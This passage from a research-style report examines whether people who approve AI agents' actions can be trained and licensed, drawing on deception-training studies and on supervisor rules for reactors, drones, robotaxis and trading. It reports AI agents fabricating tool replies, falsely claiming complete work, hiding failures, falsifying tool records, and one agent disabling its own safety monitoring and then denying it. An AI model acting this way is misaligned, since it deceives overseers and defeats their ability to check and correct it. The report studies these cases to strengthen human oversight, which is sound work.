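Six sets of 185 come to 1,110 people. Detecting a smaller improvement, such as a rise from 13.6% to 20%, would require more than 500 people in each set, though an improvement that small might not justify compulsory training.

The researchers would also have to measure the false-alarm rate, which most training experiments leave out. They should include some harmless requests that look alarming, such as a command that deletes a folder of temporary files, because almost nobody refuses ordinary ones, such as a request to read a file. A course that taught people to refuse anything containing the word "delete" would then count as a failure.

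Some of the dangerous requests should also be of a kind that never came up in the practice session, to test whether the skill carries over. Anyone who approved a dangerous request should judge it again at the end, to separate people who hadn't read it from people who hadn't recognised the danger.

A large AI company could afford all of this. Anthropic has already paid for a test nearly that large. If the vendor had first given a random third of the testers an hour of practice and another third a lecture, Anthropic would know by now whether either was worth requiring.

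## Can people be trained to notice when an AI deceives them?

Training helps people catch some human lies and some AI-generated faces, but the gains are modest and may come partly from people becoming more suspicious in general. The experiments also didn't test whether people can judge an AI agent's account of its own work, which is the skill an approver needs. For example, an agent that asks to delete old records may say it has already backed them up. If the backup doesn't exist, an approver who believes the agent can lose the data by approving a request that seemed sensible.

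### Why a false report is harder to catch than a mistake

Suppose the backup failed and the agent misread the result. Its report may still contain signs of the mistake, such as a file size of zero, which a careful approver could notice. A deceptive report is harder to catch because it contains what a successful backup would have produced. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026) tests AI systems on research tasks when they lack the data or tools they need. In one case, the model Qwen needed to call Anthropic's service but had no access key. It made up the service's reply, including a message number and realistic usage figures, and wrote a full report without mentioning that the reply was invented.

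Calling this deception need not imply that the agent meant to mislead anyone. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), agents whose tools had failed asserted a value or invented an excuse in 10% to 25% of cases, depending on their instructions. They reported the failure honestly when the tool's response clearly marked it. One extra sentence of instructions also cut the dishonest answers about tenfold, so much of this behavior looks more like bad guessing than lying.

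Other cases are harder to excuse. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) studies agents that conceal failures from their users. The logs contain messages such as "No results found!" shortly before the agent gives a confident answer. In both kinds of case, the approver receives a false report and can't tell from its wording that it is false.

### How often agents misreport their work

The most detailed evidence comes from Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. They asked agents running 12 models to review sets of files, such as the code of a billing service, and to explain what the review had covered. Software recorded which files each agent had read, and an AI judge compared that record with the agent's report. A file counted as read if the agent had seen even one line unique to it.

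Agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs, the agent falsely claimed to have read everything, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the unread files. Of the 988 reports that disclosed no unread files, 622 (63%) came from incomplete reviews, so a reader who assumed these reviews were complete would have been wrong about most of them.

The false claims also hid problems in the files. Smyth and colleagues had planted defects, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file.

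These rates are probably too high for ordinary work. The researchers used large collections with the evidence scattered across many files, partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour. But the tasks were feasible, and nobody pressed the agents to lie. *AgentDecept* (2026) adds such pressure to its tests of nine models and finds that they deceive mostly when an authority gives orders or when tools and files are corrupted.

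*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of failures that users had reported, found that 10.3% of them involved an agent misreporting what it had done. One user discovered that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged, although it had reported otherwise. The 10.3% is a share of reported failures, not of all tasks, and it excludes false reports that users never discovered.

In a more serious case, which OpenAI disclosed in October 2026, an agent running its GPT-6 Astra model disabled its own safety monitoring during an internal coding job, then denied it to the programmer, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). OpenAI couldn't say whether the agent had followed its instructions too eagerly or had a tendency to evade monitoring. The case shows that people can't rely on an agent's own account of what it did, though one case can't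 establish how common such denials are.

### Models that learn to convince their judges

How companies train models may partly explain this. People or other AI systems rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. If the rater can't see what the model did, a report that mentions a gap in the work may score lower than one that describes the work as complete.

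In 2024, Wen and colleagues found that training on human approval could make models better at convincing evaluators without making them correspondingly more accurate. Smyth and colleagues report that in 2025, OpenAI traced its o3 model's false claims about its own actions to graders that had rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI then trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The three later OpenAI models in the file-review test still gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. The extra training may have helped, but it didn't solve the problem. More capable models from the same company were no more honest about incomplete work.

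This history is a reason to doubt any course built around telltale signs. If raters learn to mark down a suspicious phrase, further training of the model may remove the phrase and leave the false claim. Mitchell and colleagues warn of a related loop, in which careless oversight affects later training. Companies can use people's decisions as training data, so an approver who accepts convincing but false explanations may help train the model to produce more of them.

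### Courses in catching human lies

Psychologists have been trying to teach lie detection for decades. Hauch, Sporer and colleagues (2016), in *Does Training Improve the Detection of Deception?*, combined 30 studies that compared trained people with untrained ones. Untrained people judge about 54% of statements correctly, which is barely better than tossing a coin. Training helped a little:

| What the studies measured | Number of studies | Effect, in standard deviations | Share of untrained people whom a typical trained person outperforms |
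|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 30 | 0.33 | 63% |
| Recognising lies | 11 | 0.42 | 66% |
| Recognising true statements | 11 | 0.06 (could be chance) | 52% |

On average, trained people did not disbelieve more true statements, as they would have if training had only made them more suspicious, so some of the improvement in accuracy seems real. However, courses that taught signs of truthfulness improved only the recognition of true statements, which suggests that training partly biased people toward the answer it emphasized. Most of the studies reported too little for Hauch and colleagues to separate skill from this bias. Unpublished studies found smaller effects than published ones (0.20 versus 0.37), so the published results probably overstate how much the courses help.

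Training had a much larger effect when it taught people to examine what someone says, such as how detailed and logical the account is (0.65), than when it taught them to watch gestures or listen to the voice (0.28). In *A test of the micro-expressions training tool*, Jordan, Brimbal and colleagues randomly assigned 90 people to training in reading fleeting facial expressions, bogus training or no training. The real training improved lie detection no more than the bogus training did.

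Training courses of 20 minutes or less had no average effect. Telling people only whether each judgement was right or wrong had a small effect (0.19), presumably because it doesn't explain what they missed. Approvers who practise on seeded errors should therefore be told afterwards what gave each error away.

Lie-detection skills probably transfer poorly to AI agents. An agent has no face or voice, and the most successful courses rely on people finding it hard to invent a rich, consistent story. A language model can do this easily, as Qwen did with its message number and usage figures. Someone trained to trust detailed accounts might even be easier for an agent to mislead.

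### Five minutes with fake faces

Spotting AI-generated faces is closer to the approver's task in one way, since the person is judging something a machine has made to look real. In *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) showed people six fake faces and pointed out a flaw in each, such as an odd hairline or a tooth in the middle of the mouth. People then judged ten practice faces and learned after each whether they were right. The whole session took about five minutes.

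The researchers tested both ordinary people and "super-recognisers", who are exceptionally good at remembering and matching faces. In one experiment, people judged single faces as real or not. In another, they saw a real face beside a fake one and had to pick the fake. The false-alarm rates below are rough estimates from the average scores for sensitivity (how well people told the faces apart) and bias (how readily they called a face fake):

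| Group | Fakes called fake | Real faces called fake, estimated | Picked the fake from a pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people, untrained | 31% | 45–50% | 42% |
| Ordinary people, trained | 51% | 50–55% | 48% |
| Super-recognisers, untrained | 41% | 35–40% | 54% |
| Super-recognisers, trained | 64% | about 35% | 64% |

Training raised ordinary people's scores from 31% to 51%, which is only from worse than chance to chance. Untrained people tended to find the fakes more realistic than the real faces, and training mostly corrected this. Trained people were also more willing to call any face fake. That can't help them when one face in every pair is fake, so the paired test in the last column is better evidence of skill. There, ordinary people gained 6 points and super-recognisers gained 10.

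Gray and colleagues recruited the trained and untrained groups separately instead of assigning people at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The trained people also spent nearly twice as long on each single face, so it's hard to tell how much of the gain came from knowing the flaws and how much from looking longer. The University of Reading's *Five minutes of training could help you spot fake AI faces* leaves it to future research to determine whether the effect lasts. The flaws may also disappear, because developers keep improving the software that makes the faces.

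Even the accuracy of trained super-recognisers, the best group, would be useless for approving actions. If 5 of 1,000 requests were harmful, an approver with that accuracy would stop about 3 of them, along with roughly 350 harmless ones. An employer would probably switch off the approval requests within a week.

### Resisting AI persuasion

*Train Yourself as an LLM* describes a role-play exercise meant to make people harder to persuade. One group spent about 15 minutes acting as a language model in training, with examples of manipulation such as emotional appeals, while a control group watched a video on the history of AI. Each of the 274 participants, all American adults, then interacted with an AI system that asked for a charity donation, tried to get money for no particular cause, or promoted certain hotels.

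The odds of being persuaded were 42% lower in the role-play group. If half the people who watched the video gave in, about 37% of the role-play group would. The estimate is very uncertain, with a plausible range of a 4% to 65% reduction in the odds. People knew that no real money was at stake, and the researchers didn't test whether the effect lasted.

The exercise made people harder to persuade about the charity and the hotels, as well as the request with no cause behind it. The paper acknowledges that it may build general resistance without teaching people to tell manipulation from honest persuasion. Among the people who agreed to pay, those who had done the exercise pledged more to the charity than the video group and less to the baseless request, which hints at better judgement. But an approver who is more resistant to AI in general might simply refuse harmless actions more often.

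People who scored higher on the AI literacy questionnaire were no harder to persuade, so the scores didn't explain why the exercise worked. This is another reason not to judge a course by a questionnaire.

### Checking the record instead of the tone

A course is much more likely to succeed in teaching approvers to check an agent's report against logs and files than in teaching them to judge its honesty by its tone. Tone is a poor guide to honesty. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which people mistook fluent writing or the presence of citations for accuracy, and a language model can produce both whether or not the report is true.

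If an agent says it has backed up records before deleting them, a trained approver would check the log for the backup command and its result, then open the backup and compare its row count with the number of rows due for deletion. The approver can do this without judging the agent's honesty, but needs enough domain expertise to know what a complete backup looks like. This method should also remain useful when the company replaces the model, whereas training people to recognize one model's verbal habits may not.

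The order of the checks matters too. About a third of the misleading reports in the file-review test (213 of 622) didn't explicitly claim a complete review, but failed to mention the files that the agent hadn't opened. An approver who checked such a report sentence by sentence could have found nothing wrong. An approver would have found the omission by starting from the task, listing the files the agent was supposed to read, and comparing them with the files it had opened. This check is simple enough to teach in an afternoon, and software could do it before the request reaches a person.

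Records can also mislead. Smyth and colleagues cite METR's investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts showed clear evidence of falsified tool records. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* describes agents that created a file and then relied on it as if it were a genuine source. A course should therefore teach approvers to check where a record came from and to prefer logs that the agent cannot change.

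The case for teaching this skill rests on reasoning more than on experiments. None of the training studies tested whether people who learn to check logs catch more false reports. The simulator experiment by Manzey and colleagues gives some reason for caution, because most of the students who followed a wrong diagnosis had already opened the readings that contradicted it. Agents can also produce records faster than a person can read them. An approver with 200 requests a day could investigate only a few, so a course would also have to teach which claims are worth checking. An obvious one is the claim that a backup exists when an agent asks to delete data permanently, though the approver can check this only if the employer has given them access to the log.

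## How are the human supervisors of other automated systems licensed?

Operators of American nuclear reactors must pass a practical test every year to keep their licences. Regulators require much less of the people who supervise drones, driverless cars and trading algorithms, and some newer rules put the duty on the company rather than the individual. Remote assistants who respond to queries from robotaxis probably do the work most similar to approving an AI agent's actions, and the rules for their job are among the loosest.

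### Nuclear operators and the copied control room

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) individually licenses the people who work the controls of US power reactors and the senior operators who direct them. Applicants take a written examination on topics such as heat transfer, emergency systems, radiation alarms and the plant's procedures for abnormal conditions, according to the federal rule reproduced in FindLaw's *Written examination*. Under the rule in CustomsMobile's *Written examination*, the senior operators' examination draws on an analysis of their work at each plant and on documents such as reports of past incidents.

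Applicants also take an operating test, which, according to FindLaw's *Operating tests*, consists of a walk through the plant and a session in a simulator or, if the NRC approves, at the plant itself. The federal regulations on eCFR define one kind of simulator as a model of a particular plant's control room, including the consoles, that lets people follow that plant's procedures. The company running the plant can write and grade the written exams, subject to the NRC's approval. But the NRC (1998) continued to run and grade the operating test itself, and described it as the most performance-based part of the process.

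Operators must then keep requalifying. The rule reproduced by FindLaw requires a training programme repeated at least every two years, a comprehensive written examination and an annual operating test. The licence conditions on eCFR add a medical examination every two years. An operator who has worked too few shifts must complete 40 supervised hours, including a full tour of the plant, before returning to the controls. The licence expires after six years.

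All this testing suits a job in which serious faults are so rare that most operators will never face a major accident. They have to get that experience in a simulator instead. The students in the spacecraft experiment had similar practice, but it helped them only with the type of failure they had practised. Ideally, then, a plant's simulator sessions would cover many types.

The number of accidents the licence prevents is hard to estimate, because US power reactors don't run with unlicensed operators for comparison. The operators on duty during the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 held NRC licences, but they misunderstood what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling water, and part of the core melted. A presidential commission found that their training had been greatly deficient, particularly for serious accidents, and the NRC strengthened its simulator requirements in the years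 that followed. The accident is a good argument for testing people on how they handle failures, which the licence had not done properly despite existing for years.

The NRC has eased its requirements for operators at plants that rely less on them. In April 2026 it published Part 53, which Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) describes as an optional route for licensing plants alongside the older ones. The new rules include a category for plants that can contain an accident without staff intervention (eCFR, *Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities*). PolicyRisk's *NRC Speeds Up Approval for Sci-Fi Nuclear Reactors* reports that Part 53 also allows "generally licensed" operators, smaller crews and remote operation. A general licence covers anyone who meets its conditions, so the NRC doesn't have to examine and license each person.

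A plant enters the self-reliant category only if the NRC, and not just the plant's owner, concludes that it is safe. The NRC makes that decision when it approves the plant's operating licence. Lawmakers could similarly require a company to prove that its AI agent can't do serious damage before letting unqualified people approve the agent's actions.

### Drone pilots and drone companies

US drone rules are also moving away from the individual licence. Since 2016, the pilot of an ordinary commercial drone has needed a certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) under rules known as Part 107. Applicants take a multiple-choice test on subjects such as airspace, weather and regulations, and certificate-holders repeat a short online course every two years. There is no flight test, so someone who has never flown a drone can qualify. The rules also limit the danger by capping the drone's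 weight at 55 pounds. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains that most pilots need a special waiver to fly a drone out of sight.

The FAA proposed a separate set of rules, Part 108, in August 2025. Knobbe Martens' *Proposed FAA Rule to Allow Drone Operations Beyond Visual Line of Sight* lists package delivery, farming and aerial surveying among the intended uses. According to AirData's *Part 108*, the drones could weigh up to 1,320 pounds, 24 times the old limit.

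For these larger and more distant aircraft, the FAA proposed to rely on the company to appoint an operations supervisor with final authority over all its drones, and flight coordinators to oversee the flights. According to Pilot Institute's *Part 108 Explained*, the supervisor could qualify through training, experience or expertise. Drone U's *New FAA Regulations* reports that the supervisor would not need a specific FAA certificate.

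It can make sense to ask for less personal qualification when the aircraft is heavier, because software does most of the flying on these trips. An accident is therefore more likely to start with a bad route, poor maintenance or a software fault than with a clumsy pilot. The company controls the first three, and an individual exam would not test them. Similarly, an exam for the safety driver in Tempe could not have restored the second crew member whom Uber had removed.

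The proposal also shows that lawmakers can give someone a pilot's authority without requiring a pilot's licence. The weakness is that the company chooses its own supervisor and could choose someone who rarely refuses anything.

Harrison (2026) reported in *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* that the FAA sent the final version of Part 108 to the White House for review on 10 July 2026 without making the text public. AirData expected publication in late 2026 or in 2027, and the details may differ from the proposal. Part 108 is too new to have an accident record. Part 107 has a longer history, but it introduced the certificate together with the limits on weight and distance, so we can't tell from accident figures alone how much the test contributed to safety.

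### Germany's technical supervisor

German law has created a job much like an approver's, that of technical supervisor. Suppose a lorry is blocking a driverless car's lane, and the car can pass only by crossing a solid white line. The Road Traffic Act, as quoted by Fischer (2025), requires a car that can continue only by breaking traffic law to put itself into a state of minimal risk, which usually means stopping somewhere safe. The car must then propose possible manoeuvres to the supervisor, who also receives information about the scene and decides whether to allow a manoeuvre.

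The supervisor can also switch the driving system off. If the supervisor orders a manoeuvre that would endanger people, the rules require the car to reject it and stay in its safe state.

A separate ordinance, reproduced by Verkehrslexikon, sets requirements for the manufacturer, the vehicle's keeper and the technical supervisor. The version adopted in 2022 required supervisors to have a driving licence and either an engineering degree or a state technician's qualification in a field such as vehicle or electrical engineering. The manufacturer must offer training in how the vehicle works and what the supervisor has to do.

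An engineering degree seems a poor test of whether someone can judge a gap in traffic. An experienced bus driver with no degree might do it better. The degree probably helps more with interpreting the car's reports of its own faults, which is also part of the job. But a degree doesn't expire, and a supervisor who graduated in 1995 may have studied nothing resembling the system in the car. The requirement is therefore close to credentialism, the practice of requiring a qualification that doesn't predict how well people do the work.

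German accident figures can't show whether engineers make better supervisors, because the ordinance bars people without a technical qualification from the job. The requirement would be expensive for a company with thousands of cars, which would need many engineers on standby for blocked lanes. In *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), Bitkom, the German digital industry's association, asked for more practical arrangements for technical supervision as fleets grow. Its members would save money under looser rules, but the complaint could still be valid.

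### The examination for trading programmers

Trading algorithms send orders much too quickly for a person to approve each one, so American regulators have instead required the people who build the algorithms to qualify. FINRA, the securities industry's own regulator, already required traders to register and pass an exam. But according to the Securities and Exchange Commission's notice of the proposed change, that requirement did not cover people who only designed or modified the algorithms, so a programmer who turned a trader's idea into thousands of automatic orders might not have needed to qualify.

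The SEC approved a wider rule in April 2016, which took effect in 2017. Schulte Roth & Zabel (2016) explain that it covers only people who are "primarily responsible" for designing, developing or significantly modifying an algorithmic trading strategy, and those who supervise that work from day to day. They must pass the Series 57 examination for securities traders, according to the National Law Review, and they come under FINRA's disciplinary powers. The SEC order also requires them to take the same continuing education as other traders.

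The exam covers securities law more than the trading software. FINRA argued that better education in securities regulation could have prevented some of the misconduct it had seen, according to Securities Lawyer 101's *FINRA Proposes New Rules for Algorithmic Trading Strategies*. Such education could plausibly help a programmer who doesn't know that a certain pattern of orders counts as manipulation, but it is less likely to prevent coding errors. FINRA was stating a belief in support of its proposal, which isn't evidence that misconduct fell after 2017.

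The rule also doesn't require a firm to have anyone registered for the design of an algorithm that an outside company alone designed, according to another National Law Review article. The firm needs a registered person only if its own staff significantly modify the strategy. Most companies buy their AI agents from someone else, so a copy of this rule would not apply to most of them.

Still, qualifying the people who set up the machine is a good idea for agents. A Claude Code user who writes a rule allowing all Python commands is making thousands of future decisions at once, and a licence for the person who clicks "approve" would not cover that user. The trading rule is at least meant to cover the person with the most influence over what the machine does.

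### The robotaxi and the school bus

On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car's software sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Nobody was hurt. This account comes from the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

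The investigators had not determined the cause when they published in March. The assistant may have had a poor view of the lights, misunderstood "active signals" or answered out of habit. Training could help with the misunderstanding and perhaps the habit, but fixing a poor view would take a better camera or screen.

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on an inquiry into seven companies, raises two other possibilities, that the assistant had no US driving licence or that a slow connection delivered outdated information. Neither seems likely. The assistant was in Michigan, and Waymo's unusual policy of accepting foreign licences applies to its staff in the Philippines. The car was standing still, and the stop arms were still out when it drove off, so a delay of a fraction of a second should not have mattered. Five other cars, presumably driven by people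 with licences, passed the same bus.

Waymo says its cars can reject bad advice from assistants, and the senator's office reasonably asks why this one didn't. It was probably because the advice concerned a fact. A car can reject a suggested path if its sensors show a cyclist in the way. But this car asked about the signals because its software needed help identifying them, so it had little basis for overruling the answer. An AI agent that asks "is this the test database?" would have the same problem.

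The companies' letters to the senator describe how they prepare assistants. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, requires its assistants to have a US driving licence, a clean record and company training with supervised practice and skills assessments, according to *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026). May Mobility's assistants can approve driving choices that the vehicle proposes outside its usual limits, which is very close to an approver's job. Before each shift, they fill in a questionnaire about whether they are sober and well rested.

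Waymo's letter describes the most thorough programme. Trainees attend lectures, watch experienced assistants, practise on replays of real events and work under supervision on the live system. They must pass a certification test for each type of request before they handle it. All assistants retrain every six months. Anyone who makes a mistake loses their certification at once and has to take remedial training before returning.

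This is much better designed than a general course on AI, because it tests people on the questions they will have to answer. But Waymo hasn't published the results. It kept the frequency of requests confidential, along with any incidents in which assistants played a part, and all seven companies refused to disclose how often their assistants step in. Without those figures, one wrong answer in Austin is little evidence of how accurate the assistants are. If Waymo's assistants answered 10,000 questions a day and got 99.9% right, they would be very accurate by most standards but still make 10 mistakes a day.

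In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for more than 3,000 cars, or roughly one for every 43. It judges them on correctness and speed. Judging them on speed could encourage them to answer before they have looked properly, though a car waiting in traffic needs a prompt reply.

Senator Markey's office found no federal standards for remote assistants and said he would introduce a bill to set some. California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted standards for remote staff in April 2026 and is phasing some of them in, according to its announcement, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

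The state's rules for vehicles under test, in California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, distinguish people who can drive a car from a distance from people who only advise it:

| | Remote driver | Remote assistant |
|---|---|---|
| What the person does | Steers, brakes or accelerates the vehicle | Gives it information or advice |
| State permit | Required | None |
| Driving licence | Valid for at least three years, with a good record | Valid |
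| Training and assessment | By the company | By the company |
| Certification | For each type of driving task | For each type of request |

Under California's rules, the person who answered "No" in Austin would have been an assistant and would have needed no state permit, even though the answer sent the car past the bus, just as pressing the accelerator would have. California's distinction makes sense for driving skill but less sense for judgement, which both jobs need. The rules also let the company decide what counts as a pass and set no deadline for assistants to requalify.

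Under California's approach, a company may send a request only to an assistant it has certified for that type of request. This rule would transfer well to software. An agent's software could send a database deletion for approval only to people who had passed a test on database deletions. LangChain's sample code has no such check.

Waymo's software was meant to handle school buses without this help. The company recalled 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 to update it, but on 9 November 2026 the federal road safety regulator opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the fix. The assistant in Austin was therefore backing up software with a known weakness, and both failed in the same incident.

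### How similar is the work of approving a software agent?

A rule that suits a reactor may suit an agent badly, because the jobs differ in how often the machine changes, how often someone has to decide, how much time they have and how easily they can practise. The comparisons below are rough, since each job varies from one employer to another:

| Supervisor | Changes to the machine | Decisions | Time to decide | Realistic practice |
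|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor operator | Infrequent | Routine ones every shift; emergencies very rare | Seconds to hours | Simulator of the control room |
| Drone operations staff | Software updates | When a flight goes off plan | Often seconds | Simulated flights |
| German technical supervisor | Software updates | When a car can't continue legally | Minutes, if the car has stopped safely | Simulated traffic |
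| Trading programmer | Whenever the programmer alters the code | At each significant change | Days before launch, almost none afterwards | Past market data |
| Robotaxi assistant | Software updates | Repeated short requests | Seconds | Replays of recorded events |
| Approver of a software agent | New models every few months | From a few to hundreds a day | Usually as long as the approver wants | Test copy with invented data |

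Approvers, like reactor operators, rarely face dangerous situations, so ordinary experience teaches them little about them. Both can practise in a copy of their workplace, but the approver's copy is far cheaper because a company can fill a spare database with invented customers in an afternoon, while a nuclear plant needs a replica of its control room.

But a reactor changes little for years, so a skill tested in January will still apply in December, while an agent's model may change several times in between. Waymo's six-month cycle therefore suits agents better than the six-year nuclear licence, though any fixed interval can miss a change that arrives the following week. Zoox, another robotaxi company, gives its assistants extra training when their tools change or the cars start serving a new area. An employer could likewise retrain its approvers when the agent gets a new model or access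 to a new system.

People who approve an AI agent's actions have more time to decide than a robotaxi assistant, who has other drivers queuing behind the car. Like the German car, which has to stop safely before it sends a request, an agent waits for an answer, so the approver can check a log or ask a colleague. Almost nothing gets worse while a database deletion is on hold. Approvers often answer in a second or two anyway, more because of habit and workload than because the job requires it.

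The way requests arrive, though, makes the approver's job most like the robotaxi assistant's. Both receive short questions from a machine they haven't been watching, and both depend on the machine to show them what matters. The assistant in Austin saw one question about one bus. An approver who sees one command without its history is in much the same position, and certification for that type of request wouldn't supply the missing history.

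Researchers can't cleanly measure how much the qualification itself improves safety in any of the five regimes, because each law applies to nearly everyone in the job at once and leaves no unqualified group for comparison. Economists have had more success studying occupations that only some American states license. California's new standards might have allowed a similar comparison for remote assistants, but a company that serves several states will probably train all its assistants to the strictest standard.

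The robotaxi companies could learn much about whether training reduces errors from their own records. Waymo logs every exchange between an assistant and a car and checks a sample for correctness. It could compare each assistant's error rate in the month before retraining and the month after, or delay retraining for a random half of the staff and compare the two groups. Regulators could require those figures before letting the company certify its own staff.

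## What should an approver have to know, and can it be tested?

An approver mainly needs to know the agent's work well enough to guess where the agent might have gone wrong, and an employer can test this by planting errors for the approver to find. The most direct evidence comes from *Looks Fine to Me*, in which 36 programmers used a coding agent to write short Python functions. Those who rated themselves better at Python fixed more of the agent's hidden mistakes, while experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

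### Thirty-six programmers and a missing refund

Each programmer did six tasks. In two, the agent's code was correct, and in two it was wrong and failed the automatic checks that came with the task, so the mistake was obvious. In the other two, it was wrong but passed the checks. The programmers knew that the checks covered only basic functions. Before handing in the code, they could read it, edit it, test it on their own examples or question the agent.

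One task was to add up a member's charges, and the agent's hidden mistake was to ignore refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the example supplied with the task might not reveal the mistake. But anyone who entered a charge and an equal refund would see that the balance wasn't zero.

| Self-rated Python skill | Programmers | Hidden mistakes fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 6 | 16.7% |
| Intermediate | 23 | 39.1% |
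| Advanced | 7 | 57.1% |

The groups are small. Six beginners faced two hidden mistakes each, so 16.7% is 2 out of 12, and one more success would have made it 25%. If skill made no difference, a trend this strong would still appear about 4% of the time. The result on experience with AI agents does not prove that such experience is useless, because a study of 36 people could easily miss a modest benefit.

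The way people failed makes the result on skill more convincing. Of the 71 attempts at hidden mistakes with a recorded outcome, 65 included some check beyond the compulsory one, so most people did try. But in 29 attempts they used only the compulsory check or added only generic ones, such as rerunning the example. They examined a risk specific to the task in 40 attempts, produced evidence of the mistake in 35 and recognised it in 30. The most common reason for failure was not knowing what to check, which a programmer can only know by understanding the task.

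In 34 of 43 failures (79%), the programmers rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. A company that tells its approvers to ask for help when they feel unsure would therefore miss most failures of this kind.

These programmers were checking finished code and spent several minutes on each task. An approver who looks at a command for two seconds may fail for simpler reasons.

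### Tutors who rejected good advice

Professional training doesn't guarantee better judgement. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, compared 47 trained tutors with 48 people recruited online. Everyone studied the same short guide to praising pupils effectively and then judged whether examples of praise were any good. In four of the five rounds, an AI system gave advice that was wrong 20% of the time. The averages for those four rounds were:

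| | Trained tutors | Lay participants |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice | 70% | 80% |
| Rejected correct advice | 18% | 11% |
| Judged correctly overall | 72% | 76% |

The tutors rejected more of the bad advice than the lay participants did, but they also rejected more of the good advice. Because most of the advice was good, they were less accurate overall. In 100 judgements, they would catch about two more errors and raise about six more false alarms. That is worthwhile if a missed error does more than three times as much harm as a false alarm, as it would with a customer database. But if only 5 in 1,000 requests were harmful, the same rejection rates would produce around 140 extra false alarms for each extra harmful request caught.

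Without AI advice, the tutors scored 70% and the lay participants 71%. The tutors had no more of the relevant skill, perhaps because the guide had taught everyone what they needed, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether domain expertise helps. It does show that a professional background is a poor indicator of skill at a particular task, which is a reason to test people directly.

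### Knowledge of the work or knowledge of AI

The evidence modestly favours testing domain expertise over general AI literacy. One study, *Human-AI Collaboration in Large Language Model-Integrated Building Energy Management Systems*, points the other way. Jung, Jeon and Babon-Ayeng (2026) had 85 people use ChatGPT to find ways of saving energy in a home, and compared groups with more or less knowledge of energy and of AI on 20 measures. Only the rate at which people identified appliances differed reliably, and AI literacy accounted for the difference.

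With 20 measures and the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about one such difference. The participants also rated their own knowledge, and they were asking for advice, not deciding whether to allow an action. Jung and colleagues cite earlier experiments closer to an approver's job, including one on lending decisions, in which people who knew the subject were better at judging when to trust an AI system.

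Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that overseers need both domain expertise and knowledge of how the system tends to fail. They describe monitoring as three steps: the relevant information has to be available, the overseer has to notice it, and they have to interpret it correctly. Domain expertise helps most with interpretation. Knowing how the system tends to fail helps with noticing, because the overseer knows where to look.

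In workshops reported in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), for example, experts in psychology and computer science had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marking of 82 exam answers, or about 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. They were happier with approaches such as using the system's strengths and weaknesses to find points it had wrongly awarded. Faas and colleagues didn't measure whether these approaches caught more errors, but 20 minutes seems too short to check all 82 answers properly, so reviewers would have to choose among them.

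General AI literacy tests don't measure this kind of knowledge. Verí (2026), in *Beyond AI Literacy*, reviewed the available questionnaires and tests and found none that covered the full job of supervising an agent. That job includes giving the agent no more access than it needs, noticing when new facts have made its plan wrong, and choosing between repairing a mistake and going back to an earlier state. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a survey of AI tools for investigators, also calls it an open question how much a person must know about language models to oversee one.

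Employers can't find out how much people know by asking them to rate themselves. In three studies that Verí combined, people's ratings of their own AI literacy were almost unrelated to their test scores (a correlation of 0.055, where 1 would be perfect agreement). All three studies came from one research group, so the exact figure is uncertain.

A test based on the job itself looks more promising. Bogart, Warrier and colleagues (2025), in *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited*, taught US Navy trainees and others to work with robots and AI. Scores on a general AI literacy test didn't clearly rise after the course, although scores on the course's own quizzes did. The researchers also wrote questions about realistic naval situations, such as what to do when maintenance reports are too vague to train a model on. The table gives the correlation of each test with three practical tasks:

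| Practical task | General AI literacy test | Questions about naval situations |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining one's decisions | 0.24 | 0.70 |
| Training a model to recognise objects | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Collecting and organising images | 0.51 | 0.39 |

The questions about naval situations did better on two of three tasks, but only ten people completed everything. With so few people, the true value behind the 0.70 could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9.

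### A test for the person who approves deletions

For someone who approves database deletions, a good test would use a simulator: a copy of the company's database filled with invented customers, with the real agent working on it. The candidate might receive 200 requests, 20 of them with seeded errors, and could query the database and read the logs before answering. Practice tends to help only with the kinds of failure that people have practised, so the errors should be varied. They could include:

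- a cutoff date that deletes more than the user asked for
- a command aimed at the live database instead of the test copy
- a step that made sense until an earlier one failed
- a report of a successful backup that the log contradicts
- a permanent deletion with no backup at all.

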